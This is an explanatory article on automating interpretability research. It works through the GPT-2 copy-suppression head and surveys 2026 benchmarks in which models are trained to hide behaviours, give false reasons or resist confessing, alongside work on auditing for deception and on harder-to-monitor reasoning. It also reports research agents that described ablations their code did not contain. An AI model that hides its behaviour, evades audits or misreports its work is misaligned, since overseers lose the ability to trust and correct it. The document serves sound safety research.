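# Is interpretability among the first research fields that AI can automate?

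## What is interpretability research, and what would it mean to automate it?

Interpretability research explains a trained model's behaviour by examining its internal computations. The model is usually a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers know the training procedure, which tunes the weights until the outputs are good, but this doesn't tell them what the model learned. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, uses the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models can do and what people know about how they do it. In the early 2020s, researchers began giving AI systems some of the work of closing that gap. Some now expect interpretability to be one of the first research fields that AI takes over.

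Interpretability research depends on white-box access, the ability to read and change a model's weights and internal activations. Black-box methods, such as asking a chatbot ten thousand questions and tabulating the replies, use only the model's inputs and outputs.

### Inside a language model

A language model reads text as a row of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score for coming next. Most current models are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of layers. At each token position the model keeps a long list of numbers, the residual stream, and every layer reads the list and adds something to it. After layer *n* the stream is

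h_n = h_0 + (the sum of everything that layers 1 to n have written),

where h_0 encodes the token itself. Apart from a rescaling step this is plain addition, so a researcher can ask how much any one component contributed to the answer.

One kind of component is the neuron, which computes a single number, its activation, for a given input. A neuron whose activation is high on the word "blue" and near zero elsewhere would be easy to explain. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they appear to respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, a still-disputed hypothesis that networks store more features than they have neurons by overlapping unrelated features.

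An attention head moves information between token positions. For each token, it computes a set of weights, called the attention pattern, over that token and the ones before it, and writes information from the tokens with the largest weights into the residual stream. For example, in a text that has already mentioned Harry Potter, a well-studied type of head called an induction head responds to a later "Harry" by attending to the earlier "Potter" and raising the score for "Potter" as the next token.

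Because single neurons are so often muddled, researchers look for features, patterns of activations that stand for a recognisable concept. A common tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features at a time:

ĥ = b + Σ z_f d_f.

Here ĥ is the reconstructed activation, b is a constant, d_f is feature f's direction, and z_f is the feature's strength, which is zero for nearly all features on any one token. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He et al., 2026) uses SAEs with 131,072 candidate features for a single layer of Google's Gemma-2-9B model. A good feature for Portuguese is active on Portuguese text and inactive on English text about Portuguese.

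A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out one task. The induction head above needs another head in an earlier layer, which marks each token with the identity of the token before it. The two heads form a circuit.

To find out whether a component matters, researchers intervene on it. In ablation, they remove its contribution, for instance by replacing a head's output with its average over many sentences. In patching, they replace an activation with one from another run. For example, while the model processes a sentence about Mary, they replace one head's output with the output it gave for a sentence about somebody else. In steering, they add a vector to an activation. Adding the Portuguese direction, for example, should shift the reply to an English prompt towards Portuguese.

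### One attention head, from question to write-up

GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to find which of the model's 144 attention heads (12 in each of 12 layers) produce the answer, and how. They generated sentences from 15 templates with random names and subtracted the model's score for the wrong name from its score for the right one. Across 100,000 examples, the difference averaged 3.56, and the model gave the right name the higher score 99.3% of the time.

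Head 10.7 (layer 10, head 7) attends from the end of the sentence back to the names, mostly to "Mary". Three other late heads do the same, with an average attention weight of 0.59 on the right name, and they copy the name they attend to. In a test on 1,000 samples, each of the three put that name among its five top-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. Wang and colleagues called these three heads name movers. The obvious hypothesis is that 10.7 is a name mover too.

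The patching experiment refutes it. For each head, the researchers kept the original sentence but replaced the head's direct contribution to the output with the one it made when the sentence contained three unrelated names. Replacing a helpful head's contribution should shrink the gap between "Mary" and "John". The gap shrank for the three name movers but grew for 10.7, which means that 10.7 had been pushing the right answer down. 10.7 passes the copying test almost perfectly when the sign of its output is flipped. Wang and colleagues labelled it a "negative name mover" and speculated that it helps the model to hedge, which would reduce the loss from confident mistakes in training.

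A year later, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, revised that hypothesis by studying what 10.7 does across ordinary text of the kind GPT-2 learned from. They looked at the cases where ablating the head hurt the model's predictions most, and found that 80% of their sample fitted one pattern: earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the text, the head attends back to that earlier appearance, and it lowers the token's score. After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier layers predict "love" again, and 10.7 lowers its score, which leaves room for "war". In the store sentence, the same mechanism lowers the score of a name that earlier heads are correctly about to repeat. The head that seemed to work against correct names therefore suppresses repetition in general, which happens to hurt the model on this task.

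They then tested the idea against the weights themselves. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, attending to a token puts that same token among the ten whose scores the head lowers most. Finally they stripped the head of everything except copy suppression and computed

effect explained = 1 − D_stripped / D_ablated,

where each D measures how far the model's predicted probabilities drift from the original, first with the stripped head and then with the head's direct effect ablated. The answer was 76.9%. McDougall and colleagues leave open when exactly the mechanism switches on, how strongly, and why models develop it at all.

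The case also shows how an experiment can mislead. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, the gap fell by only 5%, because other heads made up the loss. Someone unaware of this could conclude that name movers hardly matter. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the compensation to head 10.7 and a similar head, which normally suppress the copied "Mary" and have nothing to suppress when no head copies it.

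The first write-up describes a circuit of 26 heads in seven classes. With all other heads knocked out, the circuit keeps 87% of the gap. But a deliberate search found sets of heads whose removal affects the circuit and the full model very differently, so the description is incomplete. No one claims to have fully explained how the model handles this sentence. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still uses the task, partly because a one-word answer makes success easy to score.

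### The stages of the work

| Stage | In the case of head 10.7 |
|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Pick a task with a simple answer; later, ask about the head's role on all text |
| Building tools | Write code that records and overwrites activations inside GPT-2 |
| Running experiments | Patch 144 heads one by one; ablate 10.7 over a large body of text |
| Interpreting results | Read the wrong-way effect as hedging, then as copy suppression |
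| Checking | Test copying directly, inspect the weights, compute the 76.9% |
| Inventing methods or concepts | Devise patching along single paths; form the idea of copy suppression |

Real projects go through these stages several times. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes guessing a component's function and testing the guess as the least formulaic part of the work, where researchers rely on intuition and design custom experiments. Papers rarely show this process because they present only the explanation that survived testing. Choosing a question also takes judgement. The same paper criticises "streetlight interpretability", in which researchers pick tasks because they are simple to define and study. This gives a misleading impression of how hard an arbitrary task would be.

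### Three levels of automation

At the lowest level, component labelling, an AI describes parts of a model from data prepared for it. Software runs the model over a large body of text and collects the passages on which a feature is most active. A language model reads them and writes a description, such as "Python code related to file I/O". Another model can score the description by using it to predict the feature's activations. For head 10.7, the AI would receive a few dozen passages where the head matters and return a caption. It would not choose the passages or identify when a different experiment was needed.

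An experiment counts as agent-run when the AI decides what to measure. *AI agents help explain other AI systems* (Gordon, 2024) describes an early version from MIT. Given an artificial neuron that responded to ground transportation, the agent tried inputs such as "tree", "happiness" and "car". After seeing the neuron respond to "car", it could test planes and boats to check whether the neuron also responded to other kinds of transportation. These agents failed to accurately describe almost half of the functions in their test set.

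Tan and colleagues later tested agents on real models. They gave ten agent configurations a concept and an SAE and asked each to find the single feature that best fit the concept. The agents wrote their own test texts and decided when to stop. The best configuration scored 65.8 overall, compared with 85.6 for features chosen by human experts. Agents came close to the experts at finding features that separate the concept from look-alikes (92.9 against 98.9), but were much further behind at finding features that steer the model's output (31.5 against 57.8). Some of the expert features came from public steering presets, which may have raised the experts' steering score. But the agents also often misinterpreted the results of their own experiments.

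*Mechanist* (2026) covers more of the cycle. A person names a topic, and a group of agents forms hypotheses, tests them with a library of 32 existing interpretability methods, checks the evidence and revises. Such a system could in principle start with "what does head 10.7 do?" and discover copy suppression. It would be hard to show that it had done so, because the circuit is now famous and the model might be recalling published work. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 describes the circuit's main parts and cites the published work, wrongly crediting it to Anthropic.

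With AI-set direction, the AI decides what is worth studying and invents the methods. For example, it would have to notice for itself that head 10.7 is puzzling, or conclude that attention heads are the wrong unit of study and propose a better one. There is little evidence that AI can do this. In *Agentic-imodels* (2026), agents evolve new kinds of interpretable model for data analysis, guided by a score for how well a language model can simulate each model's behaviour from its written form. Data-analysis agents did 8% to 73% better on a benchmark with these models than with standard tools. The agents arguably invented new methods, but people chose the score, and the work did not examine the inside of a large neural network.

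Even in research that its makers describe as end-to-end, a person usually still decides some of the direction. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) distinguishes between who sets the area, who picks the question, and who selects which results to show. In its five runs, which were on societal problems rather than interpretability, a person set the area in a sentence or two and the agent did the rest.

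AI companies report a similar division of labour. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an experiment in which agents built on Claude models studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents recovered 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's potential. Two human researchers had recovered about 23% in a week. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) divides AI research and development into execution, review and decision-making, and finds decision-making the least automated. But it also reports that the share of this work that Claude "leads" at Anthropic rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August.

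Claims about "automating interpretability" often fail to distinguish these levels. Barez and colleagues use "automated interpretability" to cover captioning pipelines, agents, and also algorithms that find a circuit by deleting connections one at a time, with no AI researcher involved. According to its subtitle, *SAEScientist-Bench* tests whether agents can "conduct autonomous SAE interpretability research", yet each task supplies the concept, the model, the layer and the SAE, and the answer is one feature's number. The distinction matters because success at a lower level does not guarantee success at a higher one. In January 2025 Sharkey and colleagues judged that fully automating the field's existing pipelines would still not yield satisfactory explanations, because the methods were not good enough. On that view, an AI could do all the labelling and most of the experiments without making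 progress on the hardest part of the field.

### First among what?

Whether interpretability is "among the first" also depends on the comparison. It could be compared with other safety research, such as the supervision problem that Anthropic's agents worked on, or with other sciences, including mathematics, where software can check a finished proof.

The third comparison is with capabilities research, which aims to make AI systems more capable. Automation of parts of it is already far along. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times faster, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview averaged a speedup of about 52 times. This comparison matters most in practice because capabilities research keeps producing the models that interpretability has to explain. Interpretability could be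 automated earlier than most sciences but still later than capabilities research.

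## Why do some researchers expect it to be automated early?

The argument for early automation starts from the kind of work that interpretability is. Its parts come from several researchers writing between 2023 and 2026, often while arguing for something else. Put together, and as strongly as possible, it has five premises:

1. Access: researchers can read and change everything inside a model.
2. Cheap experiments: the experiments run on a computer, quickly and at low cost.
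3. Many similar tasks: the work splits into a large number of small tasks that resemble one another.
4. Routine engineering: much of the work consists of writing and running familiar kinds of code.
5. Testability: researchers can test a claim by using it to predict a model's activations (simulation) or by intervening on the model.

Conclusion: AI can take over interpretability research before it takes over fields that lack these properties.

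An AI agent that suspects that attention head 10.7 in GPT-2 suppresses repeated words can download the model, ablate the head, rerun a few thousand sentences and compare the predictions the same day. A biologist who suspects that a protein causes a disease has to grow cells, can measure only some of what goes on in them, and may wait weeks for an answer.

### Where the premises come from

Jan Leike gave the best-known version of the access premise in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin. At the time, Leike co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which was trying to work out how to make superhuman AI do what people intend. Leike said that researchers have "perfect brain scanners" for artificial networks, because they can measure every activation exactly, at every moment, and make any precise change they like. No neuroscientist can do this with a brain. But Leike added that people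 still don't understand how the networks work. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind made the same point to Wiblin in 2025, saying that researchers know exactly what a network does mathematically but not what it means. Access therefore gives researchers data and lets them run experiments, but someone still has to find the explanation.

In May 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues used GPT-4 to write and score an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in a version of GPT-2 (*Language models can explain neurons in language models*, 2023). OpenAI's announcement gave two reasons for automating this work: people can't inspect a network with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters by hand, and an automated method "scales with the pace of AI development" because better models will write better explanations.

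The results gave this second reason mixed support. Just over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, received an explanation that scored at least 0.8, meaning that, according to GPT-4, the explanation covers most of what strongly activates the neuron. The vast majority of explanations scored poorly, and GPT-4's were worse than those that people wrote. Scores rose when a more capable model wrote the explanations, which supports the rationale, but fell when the model being explained was larger. AI progress produces both better explainers and models that are harder to explain, so the method keeps pace only if the explainers improve faster than the difficulty grows.

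Leike also used the project to argue that a useful method has to work in fine detail, so that it misses nothing important, and cover the whole network, because what researchers are looking for could be anywhere. People examining individual neurons achieve only the detail, but a program that runs on every neuron could achieve both, and a developer could extend it to a larger model by paying for more computing. OpenAI had never hired people to go through all the neurons, since that would have made no sense. On this view, automation can replace human labour and also make feasible projects that nobody would have attempted by hand. Leike also stressed that explanations are scored automatically, so researchers can revise them to raise the score.

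Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, also relied on the premise that interpretability involves many similar tasks. Karnofsky's *Success without dignity* (2023) sketches how the world might avoid an AI catastrophe even if the field of AI safety barely grows. Karnofsky wrote that interpretability looks promising for automated research because AIs might "grind through large numbers of analyses" fairly quickly and so work out how a bigger, more advanced system thinks. Karnofsky added in a footnote that the work would suit large numbers of relatively narrow AI researchers. This is a guess, offered without evidence, but it adds to the argument the idea that the AI doing the research could be less capable than the AI it studies. In OpenAI's project, by contrast, GPT-4 explained a much weaker model.

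In a November 2025 talk, *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chenhao Tan (2025) called the field a "dream problem" for research agents. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of interpretability that looks for the mechanisms behind a model's behaviour, as in the study of head 10.7. Most experiments need only a model and some computing power, and people have already written the toolkits. Many findings are causal claims, which an agent can check by ablating the component. By then, general-purpose coding agents such as Claude Code could search for a circuit when told to, without special preparation. *Mechanist*, the system with a library of 32 methods, likewise used a general-purpose model, Claude Opus 4.7, for every stage of the research in its four case studies.

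According to Chenhao Tan, the bottleneck had moved from running experiments to reviewing and trusting the agents that run them, some of which reported ablations that their code didn't contain. Tan said automation will not advance interpretability unless researchers can also automate part of the evaluation.

Bills and colleagues credit Nick Cammarata with the initial idea of having GPT-4 explain neurons. In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* proposed "rapid normal science", which means studying the network's own neurons and circuits, watching data flow through them, and testing explanations with experiments "at agentic scale". This is a more ambitious use of agents than captioning, and it depends on Cammarata's finding, based partly on preliminary audits, that most neurons in large models are understandable as they are. If that is right, agents could work directly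 on the original network without first training an SAE.

Jan Leike, one of the argument's main sources, did not expect AI to take over the hardest part of interpretability by default, which complicates the routine-engineering premise. In Filan's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), another interview from that summer, Leike divided the tasks of alignment research into two kinds. The first is ordinary machine-learning work, such as implementing experiments, running them and looking at the results. Leike expected AI to become good at this anyway, as a by-product of general progress. The second is answering questions about research direction, and one of Leike's two examples was how to make progress in interpretability. Leike thought automating this second kind would take deliberate effort.

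### From convenient properties to early automation

The five premises describe interpretability, but the conclusion compares it with other fields. The argument therefore also needs the claim that AI automates fields with these properties sooner than fields without them.

The best evidence for that claim comes from neighbouring work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in a model, including deception and sycophancy. They chose these problems for reasons close to the premises above. Public benchmarks already measured success, and the need for human researchers to propose, run and check each method was holding back progress. Using benchmarks also meant that the results didn't depend on human judges, who might miss an agent's mistakes. Each agent searched the literature,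 proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and kept trying to raise its score. The best of these methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Starting the agents from the researchers' ideas didn't improve the results.

This is good evidence that short experiments and a clear score lead to early automation, but weaker evidence about interpretability, because the agents changed a model's behaviour without having to explain it. Chen and colleagues contrast their problems with hard-to-supervise tasks, which lack clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One of their examples is eliciting latent knowledge, which means finding out what a model knows but doesn't say. Many people want interpretability for that purpose. Whether the field belongs with the benchmarked problems or the hard-to-supervise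 ones depends mostly on the testability premise.

### A weak conclusion and a strong one

People who expect early automation can mean two different things. The weak conclusion is that AI will do much of today's interpretability work, such as labelling components and running standard experiments, earlier than it does a similar share of the work in fields that lack the five properties. The strong conclusion is that AI will produce a full understanding of models before it is broadly superhuman, that is, better than people at nearly all intellectual work. Both conclusions rest on the same premises but depend on them in different ways.

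| Premise | What the weak conclusion needs | What the strong conclusion needs |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Agents can run the experiments | Internals also show things that behaviour doesn't |
| Cheap experiments | Low cost on small and medium-sized models | Affordable experiments on the largest models |
| Many similar tasks | Helpful, but not essential | Many tasks, whose results add up to an account of the whole model |
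| Routine engineering | Most of the work is routine | AI can do the part that isn't routine as well |
| Testability | Tests that catch most wrong claims | A test that shows when an explanation is complete |

Small models with public weights are clearly accessible and cheap to experiment on, so neither condition is likely to undermine the weak conclusion. If the work didn't split well, one agent could still do it in sequence, only more slowly. The weak conclusion would hold even if looking inside models gave little advantage. Barez and colleagues report in their survey that current tools, such as activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about another model's activations), bring no clear gains to interpretability agents. If that remained true, the research would be less useful, but AI could still do it.

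Two failures would each sink the weak conclusion. If most of the effort goes into deciding what to look at and what a result means, then the routine part is too small for its automation to amount to much. And if only an expert can tell a good finding from a bad one, people will spend their time checking what the agents produce. Leike told Filan that the large gains come only when AI does 99% or 99.9% of the tasks. A simple formula shows why. If AI does a share *f* of the work in negligible time, and people do the rest at their old speed, then

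output multiplier = 1 / (1 − f).

If AI automates 90% of the work, the field becomes ten times as productive, and at 99% it becomes a hundred times as productive. The remaining work includes checking the AI's results. If reviewing an agent's result takes a fifth of the time a person would have needed to do the research, output can rise at most fivefold, however many agents are running.

The strong conclusion fails if any one row in the table doesn't hold. It also depends on assumptions that the five premises don't cover. One is that AI can invent better methods, since Sharkey and colleagues judged that the existing ones aren't good enough. Another is that a full explanation exists in a form that people can use. Leike told Wiblin that nothing guarantees in advance that a model thinks in human-like concepts, and OpenAI warned that some neurons might represent concepts for which people have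 no words. The strong conclusion also requires the explanation to be ready before AI is broadly superhuman, so AI with at most modest advantages over people would have to produce it.

The leading human teams have moved away from this goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's team said it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a similar shift at Anthropic, from fully understanding models to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. As a result, agents have no finished example to learn from, and fewer people are working out what one would look like. This doesn't refute the strong conclusion, because AI might still reach a goal that people have moved away from.

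Most of the optimists quoted here claim that AI could automate something between writing captions and giving a full account of a model. Karnofsky's automated researchers, for example, only have to reach a conclusion about how a system thinks, such as whether it is deceiving its users, which takes much less than a full account.

### Why the order matters

AI progress that automates interpretability will also produce models that are harder to oversee. Proponents hope that the tools for inspecting models will improve before the models that most need inspecting arrive. If the models arrive first, developers will have to decide whether to trust a highly capable system without a good way to inspect it.

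Under Leike's plan, people would align a system about as capable as themselves, that system would help to align its successor, and so on, with enough confidence at each step to take the next. Much of that confidence has to come from checks that played no part in training. Leike told Wiblin that interpretability is a good candidate because researchers could search a finished model for signs of deception. They shouldn't train the model to remove those signs, since this would probably just make interpretability tools useless. The same check matters for the automated researcher, because it might persuade people to adopt safety techniques that don't work.

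Automating interpretability is circular, because the AI that builds the inspection tools is one of the systems that people need to inspect. Narrow agents reduce this problem but don't remove it. An agent that receives one circuit and one question has less opportunity to mislead anyone than an agent that runs the whole research programme, but the strong conclusion probably requires something closer to the second kind of agent.

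Evidence from 2026 has made the order in which research fields are automated more pressing. Developers currently oversee models largely through black-box methods, by reading their outputs and written reasoning. Lindsey expects this to work less well as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

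Karnofsky accepts that AI will speed up capabilities research too, and that there might be only months between roughly human-level AI and something far more capable. But safety research wouldn't have to keep up for long if it produced one convincing demonstration of danger, or one solution that kept working as models improved. Another reason for hope, Leike told Filan, is that alignment is the smaller field and so gains more from the same amount of help. If AI adds the equivalent of 1,000 researchers to a field of 100 and to a field of 10,000, the small field becomes eleven times as large, while the large one grows by a tenth. This assumes that both fields get equal help, but the companies that own the computing power decide how to divide it.

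The five premises suggest that interpretability will be automated before fields that lack its advantages, such as laboratory biology. They give no reason to expect it to be automated before capabilities research, which has most of the same advantages. Capabilities research also runs on computers, much of it is engineering, and its scores are often clearer than interpretability's.

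## Does access to a model's internals give AI researchers an advantage?

The access premise is true of neural networks. As Leike said, researchers can measure and change every activation exactly. They can also rerun an experiment with the same input and get the same activations, apart from small rounding differences on some hardware. When a researcher ablates an attention head, nothing else about the experiment changes, so any difference in the output must come from the ablation.

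Neuroscientists have much less access to the brain than AI researchers have to a model. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and the best implanted electrodes record from perhaps a few thousand of them at once. Scanners cover the whole brain, but each point in the image averages over hundreds of thousands of cells, and the blood-flow signal they measure lags the activity by seconds. The brain also learns and tires between trials, so no trial repeats exactly. In animals, researchers can switch some groups of cells on and off with light, but they can't edit individual connections at will.

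Much of this advantage over neuroscience is available without access to the model's internals. An agent that only chats with a model can repeat a question exactly or change one word, and compare the answers, thousands of times in an afternoon. The fair comparison is therefore between an agent with internal tools and one that is good at black-box methods.

Some questions require access to a model's internals. For example, chatting with GPT-2 wouldn't reveal which attention head suppresses repetition. But the strong conclusion and the hope of catching a deceptive model both depend on internals also revealing things about behaviour that an agent couldn't learn by questioning the model. Several benchmarks from 2026 test whether they do.

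### Pando: models that won't explain themselves

If an agent uses an SAE to work out a model's hidden rule, the SAE deserves credit only if the agent couldn't have learned the rule by asking the model. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, April 2026) introduces a benchmark built around this problem. The team fine-tuned Google's small Gemma-2-2B model 720 times, each time to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. Every input lists ten named fields. In one scenario the fields describe a car, including its colour and horsepower. Others involve choosing a film or deciding whether to break a safety policy. Each rule is a decision tree that uses one to four of the fields. For example, a rule might be to answer yes only if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70.

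A third of the models learned to give the true reason after each answer. Another third learned only to answer, so asking them for a reason is not very useful. The rest learned to confidently give a false reason, naming only fields that the rule doesn't use.

The agent sees ten random inputs with the model's answers. GPT-5.1 infers a rule from them, and GPT-4.1 applies that rule to 90 inputs whose answers the agent hasn't seen. Some versions of the agent also receive the model's own explanation, which the researchers obtain by starting its reply with "yes, because" or "no, because". Others receive the output of one white-box method, run on the same ten inputs:

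- Gradients measure how strongly a small change to each field would move the model's answer. Relevance patching (RelP) is a refined version of this.
- The logit lens treats a middle layer's residual stream as if it were the last layer's, and lists the tokens it would favour.
- The SAE method lists the features that matter most to the answer, with a description of each.
- Circuit tracing maps how features influence one another on the way to the answer.

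The table gives the percentage of the model's decisions that each version predicted correctly.

| Extra information for the agent | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
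| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Asking the model to explain its behavior was the best method when its explanations were accurate, but worse than having no extra information when they were false. RelP still added 3.7 points when the explanations were false. The logit lens, SAEs and circuit tracing, among the field's best-known methods, gave no reliable benefit in any condition.

RelP's lead was larger on other measures. On a combined score for naming the right fields and no others, the agent got 78.4 with RelP and 61.6 without it when the model gave no explanation. With three examples instead of ten, RelP's lead in accuracy grew to about 10 points. But a simple program that didn't use the model's internals scored 78.5% with false explanations, almost level with RelP. The program assumed that the rule was a decision tree and took a vote among trees that fitted the ten examples, so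 knowing what kind of rule to look for helped about as much as the best tool for examining the model's internals.

Zhong and colleagues also proved a limit on what any internal tool can add:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(I / 2).

Here I is the information about the model's next answer that the tool's output adds to what the agent already has from the examples, the explanation and the new input. If I is 0.02 (a fair coin flip carries 0.69), even a perfect agent can gain at most 10 percentage points. If the agent can already predict the answer with certainty from the model's behaviour, I is zero and the tool can't help.

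To find out why most of the tools carried so little information, the researchers checked what each method's scores depended on. Whether a field was part of the rule explained an extra 56% of the variation in RelP's scores, but only an extra 2% for the logit lens, whose scores depended mainly on which field was being scored. So the logit lens can show that the model represents a car's colour, but not whether the colour affects the decision.

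In Pando, Zhong and colleagues also tried to automate tool-building by asking a research agent, Claude Code, to improve an interpretability agent. Claude Code tried 78 variants over about 25.5 hours, at a cost of around $600. People managed the process and offered encouragement but gave no advice on methods. The final version scored 82.7% on the car scenario used for development and 80.6% on the other two, compared with 80.7% and 79.2% for RelP, the best single method. These gains are small and mostly within the margin of error, although the interpretability agent's improvement in naming the right fields was more robust.

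The search shows that an agent can do this kind of engineering without technical help. The agent's gain was about as large as the gain from replacing plain gradients with RelP, which people invented. But it achieved this by combining RelP with better prompts and automatically generated candidate rules. More than 45 of its attempts failed, including ones with SAE features and attention weights, and it found no new source of information inside the model.

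Some of the poor results may be due to the test models rather than the tools. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined 80 of the Pando models that give no explanation. These models had lost some of their ability to chat, and their written reasoning no longer resembled the original Gemma's. They retrained the models on the same rules with a gentler method, which reversed much of this damage. The logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities recovered most. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that Pando understates how well the logit lens works.

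### Auditing models with hidden behaviours

In a real audit, unlike in Pando, the auditor doesn't know what kind of behaviour to look for. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) uses 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each given one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests, and trained not to confess it. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and then made ten guesses. When it could only chat with the model, it found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs.

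The best additions were black-box tools in which a second AI wrote many varied prompts and returned all the replies. The agent succeeded in 58.0% of runs with one of these tools, which has the model continue raw text with no chat format. The effect of white-box tools depended on how the researchers trained the model. On models that learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had the milder training against confessing, five white-box tools raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models with the stronger training against confessing, the same tools made the agent slightly worse. One tool, which steers the model towards honesty, cut overall success to 22.3%, as it often produced confessions to faults the model didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads.

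White-box tools sometimes helped the agent find behaviours that it missed in ordinary chat. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The agent found this in 1 of 16 runs by chatting, 8 with an SAE and 14 by questioning an activation oracle. But it also found it in 15 runs with each of two black-box tools.

It is hard to tell how far such results carry over to real models, because every hidden behaviour in these studies was planted. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg et al., 2026) used seven training methods to plant three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. Although the training was adjusted so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, white-box tools exposed it much better in some of them than in others. Quirks worked into a model's normal training, which is closer to how real flaws arise,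 were often harder to find than quirks added afterwards. Benchmarks that add quirks afterwards may therefore make white-box tools look too good, which is the opposite of the problem with Pando.

The clinical audits by Wang, Bau and Wallace gave similarly mixed results. They trained 163 models to have one of three biases, such as recommending lower doses for Asian patients, and checked that each model showed its bias reliably. All three white-box tools they tried helped an agent find the racial bias, but steering made the agent worse at finding a bias about age. Without internal tools, the agent's success depended heavily on whether the bias appeared in the model's written reasoning.

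### Behaviour that nobody planted

The best evidence for white-box tools comes from Anthropic. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model together. The first turns an activation into a paragraph of English, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that paragraph. The smaller the error, the more information the paragraph must contain. The researchers then gave the tool to agents investigating a model that Marks and colleagues had trained to pursue a hidden objective. These agents found the root cause more often than agents without the tool, and could succeed without seeing the model's training data.

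Anthropic also used the tool on a real model, Claude Opus 4.6, before releasing it. Early versions sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The tool's descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led staff to faulty training examples, in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language. The descriptions can contain false details, so staff look for themes that recur across them and check the conclusions by other means.

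*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such tools help agents explain ordinary behaviour, and found no benefit. Barez and colleagues base their judgement that internal tools bring agents no clear gains on this result. The researchers had good reason to hope the tools would help, because Karvonen led the work that introduced activation oracles and the other three helped to develop Anthropic's tool.

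They found the behaviours by running models on real user conversations. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B gave the wrong range for a function called randomNum(max, min) in a short program. Its answer for randomNum(10, 2) was 2 to 9, but the correct range is 2 to 11. An investigating agent tested whether the names "max" and "min" were causing the error by changing them to "a" and "b". Errors fell from 26 in 30 replies to 1 in 30. A typical investigation cost about $2 and used no tools for examining the model's internals.

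A second agent then had to predict such results by reading the conversation and a proposed edit and estimating the chance that the edit would change the behaviour. Its score was how often it ranked an edit that changed the behaviour above one that didn't, so guessing scores 0.5. Over 1,294 proposed edits, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.814 from the text alone, 0.810 with an activation oracle, 0.808 with Anthropic's activation-to-text tool and 0.812 with an SAE. GPT-5.5 also did no better with the tools, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did much worse with two of them.

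In one case, Gemma filled in the name of a streamer, "xqc", for a user who hadn't named one, copying it from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. The activation-to-text tool described famous streamers, so the agent wrongly concluded that the default setting didn't matter. Karvonen and colleagues found that the tool's output usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but explicitly stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that had a real effect. This fits Pando's finding that most tools show what a model represents but not how the model uses it. A planted secret is easier to spot because it appears in the activations even though the prompt doesn't mention it.

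They also questioned the value of internal tools for suggesting explanations. They described four behaviours from Anthropic's study to older Claude models and asked the models to guess the causes. The right cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. However, the people who wrote the descriptions already knew the causes, which may have made the guessing easier.

The study has two important limits. Its agents could read activations but not change them, because changing them comes close to running the experiment whose result they had to predict. This excluded ablation, patching and steering, which provide much of the value of white-box access. The study also covers only behaviour that someone can explain by editing the prompt. Developers most want internal tools for cases where no such edit exists, such as when a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. Karvonen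 and colleagues acknowledge this second limit, but regard failure on the easier cases as a bad sign for the harder ones.

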